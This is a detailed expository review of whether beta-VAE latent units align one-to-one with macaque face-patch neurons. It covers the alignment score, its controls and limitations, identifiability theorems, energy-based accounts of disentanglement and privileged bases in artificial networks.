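Higgins, Chang and colleagues then used lasso regression to predict each neuron's response from a network's latent units. The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many small weights to exactly zero. They chose the sparsest weights whose prediction error was within one standard error of the lowest. A neuron that follows one latent unit should have one large weight.

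Let R(d, j) be the absolute weight of latent unit d in predicting neuron j. Dividing by the neuron's total weight turns these into shares:

p(d, j) = R(d, j) / [R(1, j) + … + R(D, j)]

where D is the number of latent units. The entropy of the shares measures how evenly the weight is spread:

H(j) = −[p(1, j) log p(1, j) + … + p(D, j) log p(D, j)]

The logarithm has base D, so H is 1 when all the units have equal weight and 0 when one unit has all of it. The neuron's alignment is 1 − H(j). With three latent units it works out as follows:

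| Shares of the weight | Entropy | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

The score for a whole model is an average of 1 − H(j) over the neurons, in which each neuron counts in proportion to its total weight:

C = ρ(1)[1 − H(1)] + ρ(2)[1 − H(2)] + …

Here ρ(j) is the neuron's total weight divided by the total for all neurons. A neuron that none of the latent units can predict has weights of zero and does not contribute to the score. Doubling every weight leaves C unchanged. Alignment therefore measures how concentrated the weights are, so a model could score 1 while explaining only one percent of each neuron's response.

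Eastwood and Williams (2018) introduced the formula in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* and called it completeness. They used it to check whether a network captured each known factor of a set of computer-generated images in a single latent unit. Higgins, Chang and colleagues replaced the factors with neurons. The score doesn't check whether each latent unit matches only one neuron, so a hundred neurons could match the same unit without lowering it.

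Silent units can inflate the alignment score. The beta-VAEs started with 50 latent units, but many carried almost no information after training. Suppose 11 units are active and a neuron depends equally on all of them. Its alignment is 0 if D counts only the active units, but 1 − ln 11 / ln 50, or 0.39, if D is 50. To check for such effects, Higgins, Chang and colleagues built a random baseline with the same sparseness as the trained beta-VAEs. The baseline scored significantly lower, so sparseness cannot account for the whole result.

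### Comparison with real neurons

Higgins, Chang and colleagues estimated what score to expect from a good match by drawing 50 random subsets of 10 to 50 neurons and treating each as a model of all 159. Because a neuron in the subset can predict itself perfectly, the subsets would score 1 if every neuron had its own distinct tuning. They scored lower, which implies that many neurons in AM have overlapping preferences.

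By this measure, the beta-VAEs did about as well as equally small random subsets of real AM neurons, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.43). Higgins, Chang and colleagues call the subsets' score a theoretical ceiling, but a model could in principle exceed it, because a random subset may contain two neurons with nearly the same tuning, which then share the weight for a third neuron. A well-chosen set would have no such duplicates. Matching the subsets is still impressive. Both scores fell when linear mixtures of the neurons replaced the individual neurons.

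### Comparison with other models

Several models served as rivals, each lacking some part of what makes up a beta-VAE:

| Model | How it differs from the beta-VAE |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Same layers and training faces, but no noise and no KL penalty |
| VAE | Same layers and training faces, with β fixed at 1 |
| Classifier | Same encoder, trained to tell the 2,100 faces apart |
| VGG-Face | A larger network, trained on 982,803 photographs of 2,622 people |
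| PCA | Produces eigenfaces, with no network to train |
| ICA (independent component analysis) | Finds statistically independent components of the pixels |
| Active appearance model | Built by hand for faces, here with 80 landmarks on each |

Most of the other models had at most 50 features in the comparison. The beta-VAEs had higher alignment than all of them (all p < 0.01). The autoencoder, the VAE and the classifier shared the beta-VAE's encoder, so neither the layers nor the training faces can explain its advantage over those three.

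Some of the p-values are as small as 10⁻⁴², but they come from comparing trained models, for example 51 beta-VAEs with 50 VAEs, all scored against the same 159 neurons. They show that luck in training did not cause the difference, but not how reliably the result would carry over to other neurons or other monkeys. The models were also selected by different criteria. The beta-VAEs were the most disentangled eighth of the 400 trained, while the autoencoders and VAEs were those that had done best on their own training objectives.

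The active appearance model's low alignment is compatible with its success in regression. Chang and Tsao found that about six of its components affected a typical cell. A latent unit for age, for example, would change several of those components together. Suppose a neuron follows only this unit, and its weights on three shape and appearance components have shares of 0.4, 0.33 and 0.27. Its alignment is 1 with the beta-VAE and 0.01 with the components, though both sets of weights describe the same axis.

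The closest link between disentangling and the neurons appears across all 400 beta-VAEs, where the networks' disentanglement and alignment scores had a correlation of 0.96. Differences in β could explain part of this correlation, because a high β silences units and so changes both scores. But the relationship also held among networks with the same β, which differed only in their random initialization.

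Raising β does not always improve alignment, and other factors also affect it. When Eastwood and Williams tested networks on images of a teapot, the ordinary VAE scored 0.62 for completeness and a network with β = 6 scored 0.59. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) applied a similar alignment score to neurons in MT, a visual area that responds to motion. A VAE with its latent units arranged in a hierarchy aligned better with these neurons than a VAE without a hierarchy at almost every value of β.

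A second measure, which did not use regression weights, gave the same ranking for faces. For each neuron, Higgins, Chang and colleagues divided its largest correlation with any latent unit by the sum of its correlations with all the informative units. For example, correlations of 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05 give a ratio of 0.8. The ratio was highest for the beta-VAEs. The researchers also calculated the share of informative units that were the best match for at least one neuron, because a single unit that matched many neurons would poorly explain a varied population. This share was also highest for the beta-VAEs. The broad pattern also held for the 62 faces missing from the training set.

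### Do the units mean anything to people?

One can see what a latent unit encodes by moving its value from −3 to 3, keeping the others fixed, and watching how the decoded face changes. Higgins, Chang and colleagues use this method to describe one neuron as sensitive to gender and another as responding to a smile. The photographs had no strong expressions, so the smile unit must have picked up fairly small differences.

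Three hundred people labeled the changes produced by the 11 units that the beta-VAE had discovered. For each unit, participants saw two different faces undergo the change and chose from 17 options, such as age, eye distance and hair length, or "none of the above". On average, only 32.1 percent of them chose the most popular label for a unit, though this was above the chance level of 11.82 percent.

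Agreement ranged from 10.9 percent for the least clear unit, which is below chance, to 70.5 percent for the clearest. It exceeded 30 percent for six of the 11 units. The average somewhat understates how much people agreed, because votes for some units were divided between closely related labels such as eye distance and eye size. For some units, participants were split between gender and hair length. This matters more for interpreting a neuron, because the two are plainly different properties, although they go together in many photographs.

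A latent unit can thus be statistically well defined, in that it recurs in networks with different random starts, even if people have no word for what it represents. The alignment score compares neurons with latent units whether or not the units have names.

### How much of a neuron's response one unit explains

High alignment does not show how well the matching unit predicts the neuron's responses. Higgins, Chang and colleagues therefore compared the best single beta-VAE unit for each neuron with all 50 features of the best active appearance model. For about 10 percent of the 159 neurons, the single unit explained more than half as much variance as the 50 features did together.

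This is a good result for one number compared with 50, and these neurons are the best evidence for a one-to-one match. For the other 90 percent of neurons, a single unit explained less than half of the response known to be predictable from a face's shape and appearance. Their responses may depend on several latent units, or on features the beta-VAE did not learn.

The second possibility is certainly part of the explanation. When regression could use all the latent units at once, the beta-VAEs explained less of the neurons' variance than every other model except the classifier and the version of VGG-Face that used its raw units. The active appearance model, PCA, ICA, the VAE and the autoencoder did not differ significantly from the subsets of real neurons on this measure, whereas the beta-VAEs did worse. (All the percentages are lower than they should be. The repeated responses needed to estimate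 the noise ceiling were not available for this analysis.)

When latent units were predicted from neurons instead, the beta-VAEs did better than every rival except the autoencoder. The results in the two directions are consistent if a beta-VAE captures a small part of what AM neurons respond to and little else. PCA on the pixels retains more of what the neurons respond to, but also much that they don't.

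Higgins, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that so few units cannot describe all the ways faces differ, and attribute the shortage to their training set. Disentangling works best with large collections of well-aligned images, often close to a million, but they had only 2,100. On a more suitable set of faces, the same kind of network found at least twice as many disentangled units. They have not shown that the additional units would match neurons as closely as the first ones.

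### Faces from twelve neurons

The last test used the one-to-one matches to reconstruct the 62 faces left out of training. An algorithm paired each informative latent unit with a different neuron to find the best overall set of correlations. A separate regression for each unit then predicted its value from its paired neuron alone, and the decoder generated a picture of each new face from the predicted values.

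The beta-VAE chosen for illustration needed 12 neurons, compared with 27 for the VAE and 30 for the autoencoder. This difference follows from the design, because each latent unit is matched to one neuron and the beta-VAE has fewer informative units. It doesn't show whether the beta-VAE's pictures are as good as those of the other two models.

Higgins, Chang and colleagues compared the latent values predicted from the neurons with those that each model's encoder computed from the photograph. The two sets of values agreed more closely for the beta-VAEs than for any other model, although the margin over the autoencoder was modest (p = 0.02, one-sided test). But this measure compares each model only with its own encoder, so a model that encoded only hair length and brightness could score well using two neurons and still produce the wrong person's face. When the latent values came from the models'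 own encoders instead of from neurons, the autoencoder and the VAE reconstructed faces more accurately than the beta-VAE did with the same number of dimensions.

Human judgement is a better test of the pictures. Another 300 participants saw 57 of the 62 faces, each with reconstructions from the beta-VAE, the VAE and the autoencoder, and ranked the three by how much they resembled the original. They ranked the autoencoder's reconstructions significantly lower than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. The 2020 preprint of the paper, which did not include this experiment, had described the beta-VAE's pictures as more identifiable and of higher quality than those of both other models.

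The beta-VAE tied with the VAE while using fewer than half as many neurons. Higgins, Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the form of a representation can matter more for decoding than the amount of information in it. However, participants only ranked the reconstructions against each other. They did not try to pick out the right face from a set of candidates, as Chang and Tsao's participants had done with reconstructions from 205 cells, so it is unclear how much of a person's identity the 12 neurons convey.

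## What the one-to-one match can and cannot establish

After finding that single AM neurons match single latent units of a beta-VAE, Higgins, Chang and colleagues proposed that the visual system may learn by disentangling. This inference requires that the latent units match the neurons' axes better than they match other directions in the same population's activity, and that disentangling explain the match better than other ways of learning would.

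### A control that averages the neurons

Regression on a whole population cannot test the first step, because reversibly mixing the neurons or the latent units does not change how well it predicts. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) gives the example of a network with one unit each for head angle, skin brightness and hair length. The three units are rotated so that the first becomes 0.75 × angle + 0.25 × brightness + 0.61 × hair length. The decoder can undo the rotation, so the pictures are as good as before, but no unit represents a single feature any more.

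The alignment score, which measures how strongly a neuron's regression weights concentrate on one latent unit, does change under such a rotation. As a control, Higgins, Chang and colleagues therefore mixed the neurons and computed the score again. The beta-VAEs' alignment fell almost to the level of a random baseline. They concluded that the latent units match single neurons better than they match linear combinations of neurons.

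The problem is that the mixing method tends to make the artificial neurons alike. The researchers standardized the responses of the 159 real neurons, drew the mixing weights from a Gaussian, removed the minus signs, and scaled the weights for each artificial neuron to add up to 1. Because the weights were positive and added up to 1, every artificial neuron was a weighted average of the same 159 real ones.

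For example, mixing the responses of two independent neurons of equal variance with the weights (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) is a rotation, so the two mixtures are uncorrelated. Without the minus sign, the mixtures' correlation is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

For many neurons, let a and b be the lists of weights for two artificial neurons. If the real neurons are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between the two mixtures is

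a·b / (|a| |b|)

The absolute value of a draw from the unit Gaussian averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, and its square averages 1. With n neurons, a·b is therefore close to n × 2/π and |a||b| is close to n, so the correlation is about 2/π, or 0.64. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 does not change the correlation. If the weights had kept their signs, the correlation would have averaged zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 for 159 neurons. In an orthogonal rotation, the correlation is exactly zero.

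Standardizing the responses made their variances equal, but AM neurons are probably not independent, because many have similar preferences. If the average correlation between pairs of real neurons were just 0.05, the correlation between two of these averages would be about 0.94.

The artificial population therefore largely repeats one signal, the plain average of the neurons. Even when the neurons are independent, that average accounts for 64 percent of each artificial neuron's variance. The control mostly measures how well the latent units align with this one direction, and it repeats that measurement 159 times. The p-value of 3 × 10⁻²⁹ does not resolve this problem, because it comes from comparing many networks that were all tested against the same artificial neurons.

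An average can also have low alignment when the individual neurons have no special relationship to the latent units. Suppose a large group of neurons depends on two latent units, with axes that fan out evenly from one unit's axis to the other's. The group's alignment is about 0.2, because neurons near the edges of the fan happen to depend mostly on one unit. The group's average lies in the middle of the fan and depends equally on both units, so its alignment is zero. Averaging therefore lowers the alignment even though the neurons' axes are spread evenly across the fan. A random orthogonal rotation would leave the group's score only slightly below 0.2.

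The fitting procedure also differed. For the real neurons, Higgins, Chang and colleagues set uninformative latent units to zero before the regression and used ten-fold cross-validation. For the artificial neurons, they left those units in because removing them affected how sparse the weights were. They also used only three folds, to save time. Any weight on an uninformative unit lowers the alignment score, so part of the drop may come from this difference in fitting.

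The control shows that the latent units match individual neurons better than they match averages of the population. It does not show whether they match individual neurons better than they match an orthogonal rotation of the same neurons' responses. Repeating the analysis on the rotated responses, with the same fitting procedure, would answer this without new recordings.

The comparison among the 400 beta-VAEs partly fills the gap. Even among networks that differed only in their random initialization, the more disentangled ones aligned better with the neurons. These networks probably encoded much of the same information in differently oriented latent units, so the result is good evidence that the orientation matters. However, a different initialization can also change which features a network learns.

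### Images alone do not single out the factors

A theorem complicates the second step, which is to infer from the match how the brain learns. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can learn disentangled factors from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the method and the data.

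Suppose that faces vary only in age and width, and that the two are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Define two new quantities:

u = (age + width) / √2

v = (age − width) / √2

The variables u and v are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. One program could draw faces from age and width. Another could draw the same faces by computing age and width from u and v. The two programs produce any given face equally often, so a network given only the faces cannot determine which program made them. If its latent units follow age and width, they are disentangled for the first program and entangled for the second.

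Locatello and colleagues show that any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density has infinitely many such alternatives, in which every new factor depends on every old one. This holds even for factors that are not Gaussian, because one can stretch each factor's scale until it is Gaussian, rotate the factors, and then reverse the stretching.

The statistics of faces do not by themselves determine that age is a factor and u is a mixture. A network that learns age as a factor does so because of its objective, its layers or some feature of its training images. If AM neurons and a beta-VAE learn the same factors, they presumably share such a bias, but the match does not identify it. Calling the brain's objective "disentangling" does not identify it either.

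The theorem covers arbitrary data sets, and defenders of disentangling can answer that faces are not arbitrary. Locatello and colleagues themselves write that real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge on the true factors rather than on an entangled alternative. The face networks give this answer some support. Higgins, Chang and colleagues report that well-disentangled networks typically learned about the same latent units from different random starts, which would be surprising if the objective and the images did not favour a particular orientation.

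In practice, disentanglement depends heavily on a network's random start. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods on seven data sets with known factors. The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores. The method and the strength of its penalty together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random start. They found no reliable way to identify the good networks without labels. To address this problem, a later score favors networks that learn similar representations to each other, and Higgins, Chang and colleagues used it to select their beta-VAEs.

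Keeping only the best 51 of 400 networks, however, makes them a less convincing model of development. An animal develops only one visual system, so if brains learn this way, their learning must be more reliable than the networks' training was.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentangled representations reduce the number of examples needed for later learning, which is one of the main reasons for wanting them. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably reduce that number. They warn that the result might differ for better-disentangled networks or other tasks, but the finding weakens the argument that the brain should disentangle because doing so is useful.

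### The pull towards principal components

Rolínek and colleagues identified the bias in VAEs. In its ideal form, the VAE objective does not change when the latent space rotates, so it does not favor a unit that tracks hair length over one that tracks a mixture of features. The standard encoder breaks this symmetry by adding noise to each latent unit independently. They assume that computational convenience motivated this choice, hence "by accident" in their title.

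Their proof covers the usual state of a trained VAE, in which each unit carries either precise information or only noise. The noise does the least damage to the picture only if small changes in different latent units alter the picture in directions at right angles to each other. PCA's directions are also at right angles, so the VAE in effect performs PCA locally, with directions that can change from one face to the next instead of being fixed for the whole data set.

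They confirmed the role of the independent noise by allowing the encoder to correlate the noise across units. On images of simple shapes, this lowered a beta-VAE's average disentanglement score from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder.

A beta-VAE thus tends to find the directions in which images vary most around each image. Whether these directions are also meaningful factors depends on the images. To test this, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, slightly altered two standard sets of computer-generated images. They trained a network to add faint patterns that made the images easier to reconstruct from the latent units of an entangled beta-VAE and harder to reconstruct from those of a disentangled one. The patterns did not change the factors behind each image, such as an object's shape and colour.

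They scored disentanglement by how much more information about a factor the best latent unit carries than the second best:

| Method, on images of 3D shapes | Original images | Altered images | Random noise of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Method based on the order of images in time | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The beta-VAE's disentanglement collapsed, but a non-VAE method was unaffected, so the factors were still recoverable. The beta-VAE had depended on a convenient structure in the images. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether natural images reliably have that structure.

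This suggests that the match in AM may arise because the neurons follow the largest local changes in face images, which in these photographs happen to look like age or a smile. Ordinary PCA on the pixels aligned much worse with the neurons, which counts against the simplest version of this idea. But PCA uses the same straight directions for all faces, so it does not test a local, curved version in which the directions change from face to face.

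A defender might reasonably reply that a visual system could discover meaningful factors by following the largest local changes. Two experiments could test this. One would show monkeys faces in which the largest changes in the image no longer coincide with the meaningful factors. The other would compare AM neurons with disentangling methods other than VAEs. If those methods matched the neurons as well as VAEs do, the neurons would be following factors of faces rather than a quirk of the VAE objective.

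### Saving energy can also separate factors

A brain could end up with one factor per neuron without anything like a beta-VAE's objective. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can happen just because neurons cannot have negative firing rates and use energy to fire.

Let two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each be spread evenly between −1 and 1. One neuron follows e₁ alone and another follows the mixture 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂. Both signals have a variance of 1/3, so both neurons vary equally. The first signal never goes below −1, so a baseline rate of 1 keeps the neuron's firing from going negative. The mixture can reach −1.4 and needs a baseline of 1.4. If energy use is the average of the squared rate, which equals the baseline squared plus the variance, the costs are

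pure neuron: 1² + 1/3 = 1.33

mixed neuron: 1.4² + 1/3 = 2.29

The mixed neuron uses about 70 percent more energy. Whittington and colleagues proved that, when the factors are independent and the neurons respond linearly to them, each neuron encodes at most one factor in the code that uses the least energy while keeping a fixed amount of variance. A second theorem, about factors that reach the brain only in mixed form, needed a correction that added conditions. In their simulations, units came to encode single factors both in networks trained with labels and in networks trained to reproduce their input, provided that the training also penalized strong activity and large weights.

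The visual system could therefore learn to recognize individuals, or to predict what it will see next, and still develop neurons that each follow a single factor. The classifier that Higgins, Chang and colleagues trained on the same faces aligned poorly with AM, but it apparently had no energy penalty, so it does not rule this out. If so, the axis alignment may be real, but the beta-VAE is only one of several ways to produce it.

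### Missing factors and overlapping ones

The beta-VAE whose units people labelled had 11 of them. AM represents more than that: Chang and Tsao estimated that at least 18 dimensions of its activity help to identify faces. An incomplete set of units can make a mixed neuron look pure. Suppose a neuron's response is

0.6 × (factor 1) + 0.6 × (factor 2) + 0.53 × (factor 3)

where the factors are independent and have a variance of 1. If the network has a unit for the first factor but none for the other two, regression gives all the weight to that unit. The neuron gets a perfect alignment score of 1, although the unit explains only 36 percent of its response.

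This could apply to many of the 159 neurons, because a single latent unit rarely explained more than half as much variance as the active appearance model. The same kind of network learned a larger set of units from other faces. Scoring the neurons against that set would show whether each neuron still concentrates its weight on one unit or spreads it over the new ones.

AM cells also respond to lighting, but the beta-VAEs could learn little about it from such uniform photographs and so were unlikely to develop a unit for it. In this experiment, a cell that responds to both smiling and the direction of the light would therefore appear to respond only to smiling.

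The need for large sets of well-aligned images also weakens the claim about learning. An infant monkey sees faces from all sides, partly hidden and in changing light, so a learning rule for the brain would have to work under those conditions.

The match is also harder to interpret when factors go together in photographs, as gender and hair length do. If their correlation is 0.7, a neuron that follows only hair length will also correlate at 0.7 with a unit for gender, and that unit will explain about half of the neuron's variance. If the network has one unit for the combination, a neuron that follows either property will align with it perfectly. In neither case would the match show which property the neuron follows.

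Correlation between features may matter less to the energy argument than one would expect. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) proves that separate neurons still use the least energy as long as every extreme combination occurs. If an animal sees some men with very long hair and some women with very short hair, separate neurons for gender and hair length remain optimal even if such faces are rare. If those combinations never occur, a mixed neuron may need a lower baseline than it otherwise would, so mixing can use less energy.

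An experimenter cannot rely on a few rare faces to separate two correlated properties, because a regression uses all the faces and the common combinations dominate it. Separating the properties requires pictures in which they vary independently, such as pictures of the same face with different hair. In Chang and Tsao's synthetic faces, only the coordinates of their own face space were uncorrelated.

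### Disentangled models and human brain scans

Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing*, applied disentangled models to human fMRI data. They trained 480 networks on photographs of celebrities and kept the one with the highest disentanglement score, which was a relative of the beta-VAE with 24 latent units. The photographs varied more than those in the monkey study, and the network learned units for lighting, background, head rotation, smiling and skin tone. The researchers labelled the units themselves and could name 16. The other eight were uninterpretable or mixed several changes. The smile unit sometimes also added sunglasses, probably because celebrities in sunglasses tend to be smiling.

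The brain data came from an earlier fMRI study of four people, who had each seen about 8,000 faces once and 20 test faces at least 40 times. Soulos and Isik used a weighted sum of the latent units to predict the response of each voxel, the small block of tissue that fMRI measures. In two face-selective regions, the fusiform face area and the occipital face area, the disentangled network did about as well as an ordinary VAE. On average across the four people, both did better than a network trained to recognize faces.

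The tie between the two VAEs is weak evidence about whether the brain's code is disentangled. Soulos and Isik found that the best-matching linear combinations of latent units from the two networks had a correlation of 0.92, so a regression that uses all the units could hardly distinguish between the networks.

They also tested single latent units. Lighting and the overall tone of the image predicted responses in the occipital face area. In the fusiform face area, the predictors included the background, smiling, skin tone and one of the uninterpretable units. Neither region depended on a single unit, but this would be true even if every neuron did, because a voxel pools the activity of many neurons. If half of them follow only smiling and the other half only skin tone, the voxel responds to both, just as it would if every neuron mixed the two. The artificial neurons in the mixing control have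 the same weakness, since they are also averages with positive weights.

Soulos and Isik accept that voxels may be too coarse to reveal single disentangled dimensions. They also point out that only a handful of the macaque neurons aligned strongly with single latent units, and they consider it an open question whether the face system is disentangled at any scale. Their study supports disentangled models as a readable way to describe brain responses, but it is not a replication of the single-neuron result.

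A limited search for work from 2022 to 2026 found neither an independent replication of the match in AM nor a failed attempt. The result therefore still rests on 159 neurons from two monkeys, recorded by the laboratory that developed the axis account. A new test would be most informative if it used faces in which gender, hair and lighting vary independently, because it could then distinguish neurons that follow only one of these from neurons that follow a mixture.

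## When features line up with single units in artificial networks

A sample of 159 neurons is too small to settle whether single neurons follow single factors, and researchers can't repeat a monkey's visual development from a different starting point. In an artificial network, they can record every unit, retrain from new random weights and change each unit's activation function. Such experiments help to explain why some features are represented by a single unit while others are spread over many.

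### Why unit directions can be special

Suppose two units hold the eye distance and face width of the face (2, 1), and a unit in the next layer adds them with weights of 4 and 3. It receives 4 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 11. Now rotate the pair, so that the units hold the face's projections onto the mixed directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), which are 2.2 and −0.4. The same rotation turns the weights into 5 and 0, and the next unit still receives

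5 × 2.2 + 0 × (−0.4) = 11

Adjusting the weights can cancel any rotation of the units, for every face. If h is the list of unit values, W the table of weights and R the rotation, the units become Rh, the weights become WRᵀ, and WRᵀRh = Wh. As long as a layer only passes weighted sums to the next one, the network's output doesn't depend on which directions its units follow.

Most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. ReLU leaves the original pair at 2 and 1, but changes the rotated pair from 2.2 and −0.4 to 2.2 and 0. Rotating these values back gives (1.76, 1.32), a different face. Later weights can't recover the original face, because the face (2.36, 0.52) also ends up as 2.2 and 0. The original pair also loses information, but about other faces, those with narrower outlines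 or closer eyes than average.

The choice of directions therefore affects what the layer can compute. Directions that a network's design sets apart in this way form a privileged basis. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) credits this term to Elhage and colleagues (2022). Renumbering the units still doesn't change what the layer can compute. Neither does multiplying a unit by a positive constant, because the constant passes through the ReLU and the next layer can divide it out.

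A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with single units, but it does not guarantee that they will, or that people can interpret what a unit responds to.

### Axis units in a face-identification network

The identity network in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* shows why axis coding does not imply alignment. An axis explained 80.0 percent of the variance in its final-layer units, compared with 67.5 percent for an exemplar. (The axis model's 80 percent for face cells was a share of the noise ceiling, so the two figures match only by coincidence.)

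Chang and Tsao found this surprising, since each output unit has to pick out one person and might be expected to respond most to faces near that person's. Some algebra makes it less surprising. The squared distance from a face s to an exemplar e is |s|² − 2(e·s) + |e|². When the network compares its units' responses to one face, |s|² is the same for all of them, so the closest exemplar is the one with the largest value of

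e·s − |e|²/2

That is a projection plus a constant. For example, suppose two people are at (1, 0) and (2, 0) and a face is at (1.2, 0.5). The scores are 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 and 2.4 − 2 = 0.4, so the network correctly picks the first person, who is closer. Axis units can therefore find the nearest exemplar without any unit measuring distance. The network still had to convert pixels into a representation that was nearly linear in face space, and the 80 percent score suggests that its earlier layers largely did this.

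The score does not measure which axes the units follow. If two linear units compute w₁·s and w₂·s, their mixture with weights 0.8 and 0.6 computes (0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂)·s, which is also a projection onto one axis. Randomly rotating a layer of such units would destroy any alignment with age or hair length, but every unit would still be an axis unit.

Mixing strongly nonlinear units can destroy axis tuning. If two units each fire only above a high threshold, their sum responds to faces far along either unit's axis, so no single axis describes it. Random mixtures of the sparse AM cells would therefore fail the test for axis tuning, so the tuning is a property of the individual cells. But this doesn't show that their axes correspond to meaningful factors.

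In *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* (2021), Parde, O'Toole and colleagues looked directly for meaningful factors by studying how the output units of a face-recognition network carry identity, gender and viewpoint. A small random sample of units was enough to identify people accurately, but predicting gender or viewpoint required pooling many units. All three properties contributed to the responses of individual units, although they separated into different sets of directions across the whole population. One possible reason is that face-recognition networks often compare their outputs by the angle between them. Rotating all the outputs together does not change that angle, so training may have done little to align these properties with single units.

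### Matching units between networks

If unit directions matter, networks that start from different random weights should end up with similar units. Regression cannot test this because it ignores rotations. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, introduced a measure that ignores only the order of the units. It describes each unit by its responses to a shared set of images and looks for the best pairing between two networks. When the networks differ in size, units can split their matches:

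score = largest possible sum of P(i, j) × correlation(i, j)

P(i, j) is the share of the match assigned to pairing unit i in one network with unit j in the other. Each unit in a network gets the same total share, and the shares add up to 1.

Khosla and Williams illustrate the advantage of soft matching with two networks of three units that have nothing in common, and a third network that contains copies of all six units. If each unit in a small network were paired with its best match in the large one, both small networks would match the large one perfectly, which wrongly suggests that they also match each other. Soft matching gives each small network a score of 0.5 against the large one, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart in the small one.

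Khosla and Williams tested whether networks share their unit directions by rotating one network's responses in steps, from no rotation to a random one, and measuring the match with another network at each step. If the unit directions were arbitrary in both networks, rotation would make no difference on average. They compared image classifiers that differed in their random starting weights, architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or training images (small photographs in 10 or 100 categories). In each comparison, the match was best without rotation and worsened gradually as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers.

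The comparison between AM and the beta-VAEs lacked this kind of control. But the control may overstate how much the units share if the responses are measured after a ReLU. If a high-contrast image raises the activity of every unit in both networks, any two units will be positively correlated, whatever else they respond to. A rotation gives many of the mixtures a negative weight on that common response, so the match will worsen even if the units share nothing more specific. Comparing the best pairing with random pairings of the unrotated units would show how large this effect is.

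Khosla and Williams also used the measure to compare four object-classification networks with fMRI responses from four people who had each seen 1,000 photographs three times. Linear regression hardly distinguished between the networks, or between the three visual pathways scanned. With soft matching, convolutional networks resembled the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, more than transformers did, and all the networks fitted that pathway better than the other two. Because a voxel pools many neurons, this is evidence about the preferences of small regions and only indirectly about single neurons.

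According to Yamins and Nayebi's *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a 2024 paper by Khosla and three colleagues, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, showed that the agreement between brains and networks extends to the tuning of single units, filters or voxels. Two systems can share such axes even if nobody can name them. Khosla and Williams note that, as far as they can tell, most hidden units in networks have no clear meaning, although the networks need them to perform well.

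### Moving the special directions

The matching experiments show that unit directions recur, but not why. One possible cause is the nonlinearity, which in an ordinary network acts on each unit and therefore along the unit directions. Bird tested this by training small autoencoders on handwritten digits and photographs, using functions that apply the nonlinearity along other directions and a training procedure that favoured no direction. The layer under study had no nonlinearity immediately before it, so any clustering there had to come from the learned weights.

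Bird measured clustering by sweeping a cone through the plane containing two of the special directions and counting the images whose activity fell inside the cone. In the main example, the layer had 24 units and 48 special directions, and the cone extended about 26 degrees to each side of its axis. If activity pointed in random directions, fewer than one image in a billion would fall inside such a cone.

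Before training, very few images fell inside the cone at any angle. After training, the number rose and fell as the cone turned, with peaks at the special directions. In another network, Bird swept the cone between the special directions, between the units' own directions and between random directions. Only the sweep between the special directions produced a clear pattern. The nonlinearity had therefore drawn the network's activity toward the special directions, while the units' own directions had no such effect.

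However, a direction that activity clusters around does not necessarily represent a meaningful feature. In some planes the peaks included about 90 percent of the images, while in many others the cone contained almost none. If nine in ten digits lie close to one direction, closeness to that direction alone does little to distinguish one digit from another. With some arrangements of the special directions, activity avoided them instead of clustering around them.

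Bird found directions in a network trained on photographs that seemed meaningful. One responded with opposite signs to vehicles such as ships and aeroplanes and to animals such as frogs and horses. The difference may reflect water and sky in the background. But these cases were hand-picked and their labels were subjective, and other directions showed no such difference between categories.

### Energy and the shape of the task

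The nonlinearity makes some directions special but does not determine which features align with them. For brains, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues proposed in 2022 that when firing rates can't be negative and firing uses energy, representing independent factors in separate neurons uses the least energy. In a later essay, *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) explain that penalising squared activity does not by itself favour any rotation. The penalty is 2² + 1² = 5 for the pair of units in the first example and 2.2² + 0.4² = 5 for the rotated pair. The requirement that rates not be negative favours separate neurons, because a mixed neuron needs a higher baseline to stay above zero.

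This explanation also applies to artificial networks, provided their units have a similar floor, their training penalizes activity or large weights, and their data contain enough extreme combinations of the factors.

An experiment by Jarvis and colleagues, which Whittington and Dorrell discuss, shows how much the inputs can affect what single units respond to. A network had to sort four points at the corners of a square into two classes, with diagonally opposite corners in the same class. No straight line in the plane of the square can separate the classes, but a third coordinate shifted them apart. When the shift was large, the network used two hidden units that followed the third coordinate. When the shift was small, it used four hidden units, each responding to one of the points.

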